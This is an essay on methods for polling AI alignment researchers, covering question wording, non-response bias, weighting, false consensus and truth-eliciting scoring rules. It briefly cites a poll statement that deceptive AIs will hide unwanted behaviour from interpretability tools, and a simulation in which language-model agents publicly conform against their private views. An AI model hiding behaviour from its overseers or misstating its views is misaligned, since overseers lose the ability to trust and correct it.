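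AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Some respondents may think of a task as short and self-contained, and of a job as including more than tasks. Others may think of one occupation that is hard to automate, or of laws and customs that would keep people in work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the definition requires only that such machines could be built. Researchers answering a survey quickly could easily read the question the same way as the specialists who wrote that review.

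A journalist could cite 2042 to report that human-level AI is near, or 2098 to report that it is remote, but neither date alone represents what AI researchers believe. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined answers about tasks and occupations into a single forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That 55-year gap partly reflects researchers' uncertainty, their disagreements with one another, and the difference between the two wordings.

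AI Impacts also varies the form of the answer. Some respondents name the year by which a milestone has a given probability of being reached, and others give the probability that it will be reached by a given year. Consistent forecasters would produce the same curve either way. Earlier respondents' answers were sensitive to such choices, so AI Impacts has kept all its versions and reports them. This seems wise, because using only one version would give a tidier result but wouldn't show how much it depends on the wording.

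Wording made less difference to the questions about extinction. In 2023, the median answers to three versions of the question about human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power were 5% or 10%. AI Impacts considers the finding robust, which is one possible explanation for the similar answers. However, one version covered only the next hundred years and another had no time limit, so respondents may expect any catastrophe to come within a century, or they may have reacted to the general subject and paid little attention to the details.

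### Agreeing by habit and guessing on request

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser measured it among the American public for *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60% of one random group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, while about 57% of another group agreed that social conditions are more to blame. These shares add up to 117%, so at least 17% of people would apparently have agreed with whichever statement they saw.

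Alignment researchers are used to picking arguments apart and are probably less prone to agreeing with a statement just because it is put to them. Hardly any of CaML's July voters agreed that s-risk research is on track, so this tendency can't have been strong there. It may matter more where voters have no settled view. The large majority who agreed with the statement on deceptive AIs and interpretability tools might have been smaller if CaML had asked voters to choose between that claim and its opposite. CaML could check by showing half the voters a reversed statement, that the tools will reliably expose whatever such AIs try to hide. The lists of GovAI's recommended practices and Yudkowsky's arguments have the same weakness, since agreement within each list always favours the same side.

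People who are asked for a probability may also invent one. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The lowest option was "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and the next was that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. Respondents who chose one of these two gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample. AI Impacts cites this as good evidence that worried enthusiasts didn't produce the 5%, and I agree. But these respondents had barely considered the question, and many of them probably had no figure in mind until the survey required one.

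Such figures can depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey of American college graduates that asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction. The median estimate was a few per cent among those who answered in percentages, and below one in a million among those who answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events. Researchers who work on AI risk every day have surely thought harder about it than these graduates, but few can have already considered all 15 of CaML's statements, and 20 seconds per statement was too little time to do so during the survey. AI Impacts says that its respondents' forecasts are rough estimates and that there is little reason to think them highly reliable.

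An organiser can test how firm the answers are by asking the same people the same question a few weeks later. If individual answers change a lot while the average stays about the same, most respondents were guessing.

### Rewriting the statement on neglect

CaML's statement that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering can be rewritten in four steps. The first is to separate animals from digital minds. The original combines them, so a voter who worries only about chickens is counted as agreeing with one who worries only about software. The second is to replace "the AI safety community" with "people who are paid to reduce the risks of advanced AI", so that respondents have the same group in mind.

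The third step is to bar the word "neglects" and ask about each thing it could mean. For animals, the questions would be:

- What percentage of these people's working time goes on preventing animal suffering?
- What percentage should go on it?
- Do these people take animal suffering less seriously than the general public does, about as seriously, or more seriously?

The fourth is to add a "no opinion" option and a confidence rating to each question. The questions no longer offer a statement to agree with, which removes the main opportunity for acquiescence, and the percentages show both the size and direction of the change someone wants.

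The table gives three invented respondents.

| | Present share | Right share | Compared with the public | Standard for "neglect" | Vote on the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 1% | 10% | More seriously | Size of the problem | Agree |
| Respondent B | 1% | 10% | More seriously | Public opinion | Disagree |
| Respondent C | 1% | 1% | More seriously | Size of the problem | Disagree |

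On the original statement, A and B cast opposite votes although they have the same beliefs and want the same change. B and C vote the same way, although one wants ten times as much work on animals and the other wants no increase. The new questions group A with B and separate both from C. If respondents gave very different figures for the present share, the organiser could count the jobs.

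## Who answers, and how far can the result be generalised?

However carefully a poll is worded, its answers describe only the people who gave them. To generalise to all alignment researchers, the organiser needs to know who they are, and there is no agreed register. Anyone can take up alignment research, and many people do it part-time or call it something else.

### Who counts as an alignment researcher?

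Michael and colleagues could define their population by publications because NLP researchers publish in a few venues with a public archive. They advertised their survey openly, asked respondents about their papers, and excluded the 153 of 480 who didn't meet the publication requirement. Alignment has no such archive, so most organisers define the population by employer and have to choose which employers to include.

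Two surveys from 2020 and 2021 suggest how much the choice of respondents could matter. Bensinger's went to seven groups, including OpenAI and DeepMind. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's went to four of the same groups, but not OpenAI or DeepMind, and added eight other organisations and some independent researchers. Their respondents gave a median probability of 10% to an existential catastrophe due to AI. Bensinger's respondents gave a median of 30% to a drastically worse future because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted, which seems to be only part of the same danger.

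MIRI, whose staff are unusually pessimistic, supplied five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey but only one of 43 in Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's. This can't fully explain the gap between the surveys, because Bensinger's median was still 26% after excluding MIRI staff and people who named no employer. The surveys also differed in format. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett offered a list of probabilities with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal.

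A list of grant recipients would include independent researchers, whom lists of employers tend to miss. But it would leave out most company staff, who are paid salaries instead of grants, and it would reflect funders' preferences. Forum users are the easiest group to reach, but many of them don't do alignment research.

The best recent estimate of the field's size is about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. It updates *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, which estimated about 400 in 2022. Both estimates were made by listing organisations and guessing how many people at each one work on safety.

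The counts are too low in some places and too high in others. A researcher at one Californian centre said it had about 18 technical staff, but the 2025 list shows 10. The list shows 25 people at a Cambridge institute, where a researcher thought that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. It also omits several Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without calling it that. In the 2022 count, a commenter found someone listed under two institutes.

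Whether a poll includes trainees could matter more than all these corrections. By one estimate, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete AI safety fellowships in 2026, about twice as many people as the entire 2025 count included. An organiser who includes them will mostly be polling newcomers.

### What the silent might think

People decide for themselves whether to answer a survey, and this self-selection causes non-response bias if those who answer hold different views from those who don't. Michael and colleagues heard from 327 of 6,323 eligible authors, or about 5%, so this bias could be large in their survey.

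Of the respondents who took a side, 58% agreed that understanding the potential development of AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. If all 327 respondents had taken a side and were a random sample, the standard error would be √(0.58 × 0.42/327), or 2.7 percentage points. The 95% margin of error would be 1.96 times that, or about 5 points, giving a range from 53% to 63%.

But the 327 chose to answer, and 5,996 others did not. About 190 respondents agreed. Among all 6,323 authors, the share who agree could be anywhere from 3% (190/6,323), if everyone who didn't answer disagrees, to 98% (6,186/6,323), if they all agree. These limits are called worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski, and the gap between them always equals the share of people who didn't answer. The table applies the same arithmetic to other surveys (own calculations).

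| Survey | Approached or eligible | Answered | Width of the worst-case range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 6,323 | 327 | 95 points |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 515 | 53 | 90 points |
| Bensinger | about 117 | 44 | 62 points |
| Schuett and colleagues | 92 | 51 | 45 points |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | 135 | 75 | 44 points |

Some results would still show majority agreement even if everyone who ignored the invitation disagreed. In Schuett and colleagues' survey, 98% of respondents agreed that AI companies should assess risks before deployment, which is about 50 people if all 51 rated the statement. Those 50 would still be 54% of the 92 experts invited. This calculation doesn't cover experts whom the organisers never invited.

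For the NLP survey, an analyst can get a useful range only by assuming something about the authors who didn't respond. If their rate of agreement is within 10 points of the respondents', the true share who agree lies between about 49% and 67%, so even this fairly mild assumption doesn't guarantee a majority.

The 58% of respondents who consider AGI a priority could be a minority of all authors. If they were twice as likely to answer as those who disagree, perhaps because a survey that asks about AGI appeals to them, the true share would be about 41%. Response rates of 7.4% and 3.7% would be enough to produce this difference. If the authors who disagree were twice as likely to answer, the true share would be 73%.

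An organiser can replace such assumptions with evidence by randomly choosing 100 authors who did not respond and following up with them by email and telephone. If nearly all of them answered, the organiser could estimate the opinion of all the non-respondents to within about 10 percentage points.

Nobody knows how many alignment researchers saw CaML's public vote, so a worst-case range can't be calculated for them. But the same method can test whether the results were affected by people who voted on some statements and skipped others. Only 73 people voted on whether s-risk research is on track, compared with an average of 96 per statement, and three of the 73 agreed that it is. If another 23 people skipped the statement and all of them agreed with it, the share agreeing would rise to 26 of 96, or 27%. So skipping probably doesn't explain the voters' poor opinion of progress on s-risk.

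### What weighting can repair

Weighting counts some answers more than others so that the respondents match the population on known traits. Among Michael and colleagues' respondents, 58% lived in the United States, but only 35% of members of the field's professional association did. For Asia and the Pacific, the shares were 8% and 26%. To correct this, an analyst would weight each answer from the United States by 35/58, or 0.60, and each answer from Asia and the Pacific by 26/8, or 3.25.

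Suppose that 51% of American respondents, 80% of those in Asia and the Pacific, and 65% of those elsewhere agree with a claim (invented figures). Weighting raises the overall result from 58% to 64%. It also makes the result less precise, because about 26 people now represent a quarter of the field. The weighted answers are about as precise as those of 217 equally weighted respondents, so the margin of error grows from about 5 points to between 6 and 7 (own calculations).

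Weighting assumes that, within each region, people who answered resemble people who didn't. Michael and colleagues suspect that they over-represented Americans mainly because they recruited through Twitter and their own networks. If so, the 26 respondents in Asia and the Pacific may be the ones who follow American researchers on Twitter, and multiplying their answers by 3.25 would increase their influence without making them typical. Weighting by Twitter use would help, but nobody knows what share of the population uses Twitter. Michael and colleagues argue that results skewed towards Twitter users can still be useful, since much of the field's public debate takes place there.

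Organisers of alignment polls have even less data for weighting responses. The 2025 headcount roughly divides staff into technical and non-technical, and an organiser could weight by that. It doesn't give ages or countries, or estimate how many people expect AGI soon, though that expectation is probably more closely related to their answers than age or country.

### Choosing a panel

By Howie Lempel's count, about half of CaML's 14 panellists seem to focus on animals, digital minds or s-risk. The panel's average answer on whether s-risk work matters more than x-risk work at the margin was +1.2, but whether that average is positive or negative could depend on who was on the panel. To take invented figures, the average would be +1.2 if those seven panellists averaged +3.4 and the other seven −1.0. If people with such interests make up 10% of the field, weighting the two groups accordingly would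 give −0.6 (own calculation). CaML knows which panellist gave which answer and could publish the two real averages without naming anyone.

CaML's *What Is the Alignment Community Thinking* accepts that the public vote may have attracted a particular kind of person too, but says that the organisers promoted it in wider alignment circles, through LessWrong and an open thread on Scott Alexander's blog, and that some of the answers suggested a diversity of interests. The promotion seems to have worked. Most of the comments date from 3 August or later, at least four days after the vote opened, which would fit a wave of readers from another site.

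That reply doesn't apply to the panel, which CaML had already polled, and it doesn't show that the public vote represents alignment researchers. A varied group can still have the wrong proportions of each kind of person, and many of Alexander's readers have never done alignment research. CaML told LessWrong readers that they could vote on the EA Forum or respond in the comments, but its results include only the Forum votes, so readers without a Forum account had to create one to be counted.

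Even fewer people gave written reasons for their votes. One July voter, Vakus Drake, commented on at least 12 of the 15 statements. CaML draws on this one voter's comments to explain why some of the public rejected the statements on compassion and on non-human suffering.

The February 2026 summit had similar difficulties on a larger scale. According to *Survey of AI safety leaders*, attendees very slightly favoured spending less on the danger of misaligned AI taking over, with a mean of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more, while those who expected it later clearly favoured spending less. A few more attendees who expected AGI by 2032 could have reversed the overall result.

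One commenter guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of thinking about x-risk and AI safety. Another named several groups with their own outlooks, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning researchers, and proposed judging diversity by whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus. That test suits a meeting, where one good critic can change the discussion, better than a poll, where a few critics hardly move the average however good their arguments are.

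A third commenter pointed out that people who expect AGI to be far off have less reason to become AI safety leaders. The attendees' median date for AGI, which had to be able to do more than 90% of jobs, was 2033. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, AI researchers gave 2098 for machines able to do every job. The higher threshold and the fourteen months between the surveys may explain part of this 65-year gap, but the difference in respondents probably explains a good deal of it.

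### Would they say so in public?

People who do answer may not say what they think. In a comment on Bensinger's results, one researcher recalled feeling uneasy about giving their true probabilities in Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey. They were giving 65% to things that reputable colleagues would probably put at 10%, and worried about making the community look weird. They gave their real numbers anyway, believing the survey was anonymous. But in two conversations with people who might be put off by high figures, they had unintentionally given lower probabilities than usual.

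Bensinger thought that someone who calls a risk unlikely but worth attention comes across as a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crank. If so, public estimates should be lower than anonymous ones. The evidence is mixed, because three earlier anonymous surveys gave lower averages than Bensinger's. He suggested that his own respondents may have been swayed towards higher estimates because they knew that he worked at MIRI and considered the risk high. CaML's voters also knew its views, which may have influenced their votes.

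Experiments outside alignment show that other people's visible opinions affect answers. In a study published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site one fake vote. A fake positive vote made a further positive vote 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Readers tended to correct a fake negative vote. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, many people repeated a group's obviously wrong judgement about the length of a line when they answered aloud, but far fewer did when they could write their answer privately.

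Seeing other people's votes would probably sway researchers with a settled view of a claim less than it sways casual readers of a news site. But one participant in *Poll For Topics of Discussion and Disagreement* struggled to ignore the visible votes and the names attached to them, and asked LessWrong to hide both until people had voted. An organiser could measure the effect by showing the running result to only a random half of the voters.

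The EA Forum links votes on its voting slider to users' accounts. A staff member explains in *DIY Debate Week* that the first version was anonymous, but the team changed it so that people would take their votes more seriously and look for the votes of people they recognised. The staff member thought the change had broadly worked. The Forum offers no anonymous option because people might choose it just to save effort, but anyone who wants to hide their identity can open an anonymous account.

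These reasons are better suited to a discussion than to a measurement. CaML's two groups also answered under different conditions, since the panel answered privately and the public voted under account names, some of them pseudonyms. I would most like to see the 89% vote for compassion repeated in private, because few people want to be seen voting against compassion on a site devoted to doing good, and CaML didn't put that statement to the panel.

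Working at an AI company could push answers either way. Employees may play down a danger to protect their careers or the value of their company shares, or emphasise it to justify a job in safety. People who think their employer is reckless may have left, so the remaining staff would seem less worried even if they all answered honestly. In the comments on his survey, Bensinger gave a mean answer to his second question of 21% for people who named OpenAI as their employer and 45% for people who named no employer. The second group may include worried employees who were wary of naming their company, but it may just as easily include MIRI staff, whose mean was 80%.

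A promise of anonymity is hard to keep in a small field, where a job title and a research topic can identify someone. The randomised response method protects people without requiring them to trust the organiser. Suppose 200 employees are asked whether they think their employer's safety plan is inadequate. Each tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes was prompted by the coin, but the organiser knows that about half the group said yes for that reason. If 65% say yes, then about 15% of the group said yes after tossing tails. Since about half the group tossed tails, the true share is about 30%.

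The drawback is a margin of error of about 13 points, compared with about 6 for a direct question answered honestly (own calculation). The method could work across a large company, but an organiser would learn almost nothing from it about a panel of 14.

### Comparing the methods

| | Open vote | Invited panel | Questionnaire to a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low: one post and some publicity | Moderate: personal invitations to a few people | High: a list of the population and repeated reminders |
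| Coverage | Anyone who sees the link | Only people the organiser thinks of | Everyone on the list |
| Main bias | Keen readers of one site | The organiser's interests and contacts | People who don't reply, or aren't on the list |
| Best use | Finding arguments and unclear wording | Learning what particular people think | Estimating what share of a field agrees |

The last method takes fewer resources if the organiser approaches fewer people. Suppose the field has 1,100 members. If the organiser emails all of them once and 10% reply, the survey gets 110 answers and the worst-case range is 90 points wide. If the organiser instead picks 200 at random and persuades 55% to reply, the survey still gets 110 answers, but the range is only 45 points wide, plus a few points at each end for sampling error. A 55% response rate is realistic, since two surveys in the earlier table reached it with lists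 of about a hundred people.

The organiser would still need the list, and the organisations in the 2025 headcount are a reasonable start. Their staff could suggest independent researchers and academics the headcount missed. If the organiser published the inclusion rule before the survey opened, people could object to the definition of the field before they knew which side it favoured.

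## How can perceived consensus be separated from real disagreement?

Respondents can understand a question and still misjudge how their colleagues would answer it. A metasurvey measures this error by asking respondents for their own views and for predictions of their colleagues' answers. The misperception gap is the average predicted percentage who agree with a statement minus the actual percentage. If respondents predict 70% on average and 45% agree, the gap is +25 points, so they overestimate how popular the statement is.

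Michael and colleagues ended each group of statements in their survey of NLP researchers by asking respondents to predict what share of the target population would agree at least weakly. Respondents chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%. They could skip these questions, but the instructions encouraged them to give their best guess even if they were unsure.

That survey defined its population by publications, so respondents knew whose opinions they were predicting. An organiser who wanted predictions about alignment researchers' opinions would have to name an equally clear group, such as the technical staff of listed organisations.

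### What each combination calls for

Researchers in a field may agree or disagree on a statement, and they may be right or wrong about whether the field agrees. Authors who want to persuade their colleagues should take a different approach in each of these four cases.

| | Members believe the field is united | Members believe the field is divided |
|---|---|---|
| **The field is united** | Authors can build on the shared view, and need new evidence to reopen the question. | Authors waste effort defending what most readers accept. A published count would let them move on. |
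| **The field is divided** | Authors build on a premise that many readers reject, and those readers may keep quiet. A published count should come first, then the dissenters' reasons. | Authors have to argue their case or find a way to test it. Another count would add little. |

The table leaves out the most awkward case, in which nearly everyone rejects a claim but believes that nearly everyone else accepts it. Members of the field then correctly believe that most of them agree, but are mistaken about which view they share.

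An average prediction can also hide what individuals believe. An average of 50% could mean that everyone predicts an even split, or that half predict 90% agreement and half predict 10%. In the second case, every respondent believes the field is largely united, but they disagree about which side it is on. Organisers should therefore publish the distribution of predictions as well as the average.

### How people's own views affect their predictions

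The second pattern is likely if people assume that others think as they do. Ross, Greene and House, in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), reported four studies of this tendency among Stanford students. In one, they asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent", and 60% agreed. Those who agreed estimated on average that 62% of their peers would agree, while those who refused estimated 33%.

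The false consensus effect is the tendency of people who hold a view to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who reject it. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári's textbook chapter *False Consensus Effect* defines it as overestimating how far others share one's views, but Ross and colleagues stressed that the effect is relative. In another of their studies, 80% of students preferred writing a term paper alone to writing one in a group. These students underestimated their own side, predicting that only 67% would choose as they did. The effect was still present, because the students who preferred group papers predicted that only 46% would choose to write alone.

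If two groups make different predictions about what other people think, at least one group is wrong, and psychologists long took this as a sign of bad reasoning. In 1989 Robyn Dawes objected that a person's own view is evidence about what others think. Dawes (1999) later put the point in terms of correlation. A person is more likely to hold a common attitude than a rare one, so finding an attitude in one person is a reason to think it common, and he saw no reason to exclude oneself.

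Suppose a researcher has no idea how many colleagues accept a claim, so she considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. If she accepts the claim herself, high shares become more likely than low ones, because a randomly chosen member of the field is more likely to accept a claim that is popular there. Laplace's rule of succession gives the exact estimate by adding one imaginary person on each side to the people observed. She has observed one person who agrees, herself, so her best estimate is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 2/3. A colleague who rejects the claim should estimate (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 1/3.

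Both have reasoned correctly, but their predictions differ by 33 points. In the sandwich-board study, the difference was 29 points, and the two averages were close to 2/3 and 1/3. The result therefore doesn't show that the students reasoned badly, unless they ignored other information they had about their peers.

Alignment researchers usually have information besides their own view, and the more they have, the less that view should affect their predictions. If two people on opposite sides both know the opinions of the same n randomly chosen colleagues, their predictions should differ by 1/(n + 3) under Laplace's rule (own calculation). The difference is 33 percentage points if they know nobody else's opinion, 10 if they know seven, and about 3 if they know thirty.

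Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, found that people rely on their own answers more than is justified when estimating what others think. In one experiment, students still gave their own answers too much weight after seeing unanimous answers from 20 randomly chosen people. Estimates from students who agreed with those 20 people and students who disagreed should have differed by about 4 points. In another experiment, 122 students agreed or disagreed with 40 statements from a personality test and later estimated how many adults would agree with each. For all 40 statements, students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who disagreed.

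Krueger and Clement isolated the irrational part by looking at each student's errors across all the statements. A student who gave her own answer the right weight would make errors in both directions, but she would not tend to overestimate the popularity of statements she agreed with, so the correlation between agreeing and overestimating should be about zero. It averaged 0.16, which is small but statistically significant. Neither warning students about the bias nor showing them the true figure after each estimate reduced it.

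The organiser of an alignment poll could calculate the same correlation for each respondent to a set of 15 statements. A positive correlation might have another cause, which is that researchers often choose colleagues who agree with them. A researcher who correctly counts the opinions of thirty such colleagues will still overestimate support for her own side. Asking respondents roughly how many colleagues they have discussed each statement with, and how many of those work elsewhere, would help to separate the two causes.

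### When both sides make the same mistake

In false consensus, supporters of a view estimate that it is more common than opponents do. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not, so both sides err in the same direction. Ross and colleagues note that the two can coexist. For example, parents who abuse their children and parents who don't may both underestimate how common abuse is, even if the abusive parents give the higher estimate.

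Suppose 60% of researchers accept a claim. On average, those who accept it estimate that 45% of researchers do, and those who reject it estimate 25%. The 20-point difference between the camps is a false consensus effect. The overall average estimate is 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 25, or 37%, so the misperception gap is 37 − 60, or −23 points. Members of the majority think they are in a minority, even though their estimate is higher than their opponents'.

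The usual explanation for the gap between perceived and real agreement is that people see only what others say in public, and doubters often keep quiet. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reproduces this in a simulation of language-model agents. In each group, 80% of the agents privately opposed a policy, but many of them conformed during a discussion. The opponents then estimated how many others opposed the policy. The average estimate was 66% for agents run on GPT-4o-mini, which conformed least, 49% for GPT-4o, and 42% for Kimi-K2.7, which conformed most. The Kimi figure is doubtful because hardly any Kimi agents are listed as estimating below 50%.

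Language models are trained on human writing and may be imitating people in such situations, so the simulation is weak evidence about researchers. It does illustrate why an organiser should collect both votes and predictions privately, before any discussion.

### Gaps that arise without any misperception

Some respondents have no idea what their colleagues think and answer 50%, or pick a number at random. Suppose that a fraction b of respondents guess in this way, with an average of 50%, and that everyone else predicts the share exactly. Then:

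average prediction = (1 − b) × actual share + 50 × b

Suppose 90% of the field agrees with a claim, and 40% of respondents guess the level of agreement, with guesses averaging 50%. If the other respondents correctly predict 90%, the average prediction is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50, or 74%. The gap between predicted and actual agreement is −16 points, although nobody holds a mistaken belief about the field. If 10% agree, the average prediction is 26% and the gap is +16 points. If 50% agree, guessing doesn't change the average.

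Guessing therefore creates the largest gaps between perceived and actual agreement on the statements where a field is most united. An organiser could easily announce that researchers agree more than they realise when many of them don't know what their colleagues think. In the simulation, GPT-4o-mini's average of 66% could arise if 46% of the agents guessed 50% and the rest knew the true figure of 80% (own calculation).

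Guessing can pull the average prediction toward 50% but not past it. If 70% of the field accepts a claim and the average prediction is 35%, some respondents must believe that most of their colleagues reject it. An average on the opposite side of 50% from the actual share is therefore much better evidence of misperception than a large gap on the same side, if the samples are large enough to rule out chance. The median prediction is also useful because it equals the actual share when fewer than half of the respondents guess and the rest are right.

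Some AI researchers seem to have guessed when asked to predict their peers' views. In the survey for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), one group gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience will exist by 2034, then predicted the median answer among AI researchers. The actual median was 25%, but the 269 predictions had a mean of 44% and a median of exactly 50%, as one would expect if more than half of the group had chosen the midpoint. Another group gave the year when the probability would reach 50%, and its median prediction matched the actual median of 2050. These researchers may have done better because a year has no obvious midpoint to choose, although *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* leaves open whether the wording of the question or something about the subject explains the errors.

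Answer ranges distort the average in a different way, because Michael and colleagues counted each range as its midpoint. A prediction of 80–100% counted as 90%. If 98% of a field agreed and every respondent chose the correct range, the average prediction would be 90% and the gap would be −8 points. If 81% agreed, the gap would be +9 points. With ranges 20 points wide, the gap can reach 10 points even when everyone chooses correctly, and no average can fall below 10% or above 90%. In practice, respondents choose neighbouring ranges too, and some of these errors cancel out.

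The predicted and actual percentages also have to be shares of the same group. Michael and colleagues asked what share of the target population would agree, but calculated the actual share only among respondents who took a side. Suppose that 45% of a field agrees, 35% disagrees and 20% considers the question badly posed. A respondent who predicted 45% would be right, but the published figure would be 45/80, or 56%. Accurate predictions about a whole field will also look wrong if the organiser compares them with answers from a small, unrepresentative sample.

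Letting respondents type in a percentage would remove the problem with ranges, and a "no idea" option would let them avoid guessing. Organisers could then report how many people chose that option, which would be useful in itself because it would show how many researchers don't know what others in their field think.

### Answers that are more popular than predicted

Researchers have also used people's predictions of others' answers to identify the correct answer. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one whose actual share of the vote exceeds its average predicted share. For a yes-or-no question, this requires the same data as the misperception gap. If the gap for "yes" is negative, "yes" is surprisingly popular, and if it is positive, "no" is.

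Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is large and famous, so most people say yes. Suppose that 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it were not. Suppose also that respondents know these percentages but not which situation they are in, and that they consider both situations equally likely before recalling anything about the city.

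Someone who leans towards yes should put the probability that Philadelphia is the capital at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, and so predict that 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60, or 78%, will say yes. Someone who leans towards no should put the probability at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, and predict 66%. Since Philadelphia is not the capital, 60% will say yes, and the average prediction is 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 66, or about 73% (own calculations). "Yes" wins the vote but gets a smaller share than predicted, so the rule correctly selects "no".

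If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would say yes, while the average prediction of that share would be about 77%, so the rule would select "yes". A majority vote would produce "yes" in both situations. The two groups' predictions differ by 12 points, which is a false consensus effect that here comes entirely from correct reasoning.

When McCoy and his colleagues asked MIT students the question, about a third correctly answered no, compared with a predicted 23%, according to RetailWire. Asking about confidence would not have helped, because those who said yes were about as confident as those who said no. Prelec and colleagues also prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, since two questions can produce identical votes and confidence but have opposite answers.

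They tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The improvement was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. Respondents predicted a vote between 40% and 60% on 81% of the general knowledge items, compared with 22% of items in the other studies. A rule that compares votes with predictions can seldom overturn a majority when the predictions are all near 50%. The economist Aurélien Baillon pointed out in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* that if everyone predicts a 50% vote, the surprisingly popular answer is always the majority's.

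Prelec told MIT News that "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention", and the artworks show why this may be true of experts. Expensive works are rare, so a professional who doesn't recognise a work sensibly guesses that it is cheap. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

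The rule's guarantee holds only if each person's vote reflects some evidence and the correct answer is more popular than it would be if it were false. Respondents must also answer honestly and have a reasonable idea of how the vote would turn out in each case, and there must be enough of them that chance has little effect. Even then, the rule finds the answer that best fits the group's evidence, and that answer may be wrong if the evidence is incomplete or misleading.

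Eighty-four percent of public voters agreed with CaML's statement that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. If these voters had predicted 92% agreement on average, the rule would favour the dissenters, because there would be more of them than predicted. That result would deserve attention if the dissenters had, for instance, seen unpublished tests of new tools. But voters might also have predicted 92% because pessimists write most of the posts about interpretability. The two percentages would then be the same even though the dissenters were no better informed.

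An organiser could look for the difference by checking which side predicted the vote more accurately. In the Philadelphia example, the actual vote was 60%. Respondents who know the right answer predict 66%, while the other side predicts 78%. If supporters and opponents overestimate agreement by the same amount, a false impression of the field is the more likely explanation. The dissenters' written reasons would be better evidence than either figure.

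In small groups, an answer can also easily exceed its predicted share by chance. On a panel of 14, the share who agree has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points (own calculation). Prelec and colleagues simulated studies with 30 respondents and 50 questions, and the rule's advantage over majority voting was statistically significant in only 40% of them.

When a poll asks people to rank five research areas instead of judging one statement, there are 120 possible orders, and nobody could predict what share of colleagues would choose each order. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) addresses this by asking people only for rankings, both their own and those they expect from others.

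### Rewarding honest answers

Prelec had used the same comparison in 2004 to give people a reason to answer honestly when nobody can check their answers. In his scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, each respondent gives an answer and predicts the share of people who will give each possible answer. The respondent's score is:

ln(x / y) + α × the sum over all answers of x × ln(p / x)

For each answer, x is the share of people who gave it, y is the geometric mean of the shares that respondents predicted, and p is the share predicted by the respondent being scored. The first part uses only the respondent's own answer, and it is positive if that answer was more common than predicted (x is greater than y). The second part scores the respondent's predictions, and it is 0 if they are perfect and negative otherwise. The organiser chooses the positive number α to set how much the predictions count.

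Suppose 30% of a large group agree with a statement and everyone predicted that 20% would. Those who agreed score ln(0.30/0.20), or +0.41, on the first part, and those who disagreed score ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. With α set to 1, everyone also loses 0.03 because the prediction was 10 percentage points too low (own calculations).

Dawes's argument explains why respondents do best by answering honestly. Holding a view gives someone extra evidence that the view is common, so she should expect its actual share to exceed the average prediction. In the Philadelphia example, a respondent who leans towards yes expects 78% to say yes and knows that those who lean towards no will predict a lower share. A respondent who leans towards no expects 34% to say no and knows that those who lean towards yes will predict only 22%. Both expect their sincere answer to be surprisingly popular, so both expect to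 do worse by giving the other answer.

The scheme assumes that respondents reason this way from shared background beliefs, and few people will work through the logarithms before answering a poll. Prelec's proof also assumes a very large group, but Jens Witkowski and David Parkes later designed a version for yes-or-no questions that needs only three people. Lehmann (2024) reviews the many schemes that followed Prelec's and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and use.

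No poll of alignment researchers seems to have used the truth serum or the surprisingly popular rule. MIT Neuroeconomics Lab's *Bayesian Truth Serum* lists applications to art, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasts. An organiser could try the serum without paying respondents directly. Michael and colleagues promised $10 to charity for each participant, and an organiser could make a similar donation depend on the respondent's score. But a few dollars for charity would probably not outweigh a fear of offending an employer, so privacy would still matter more.

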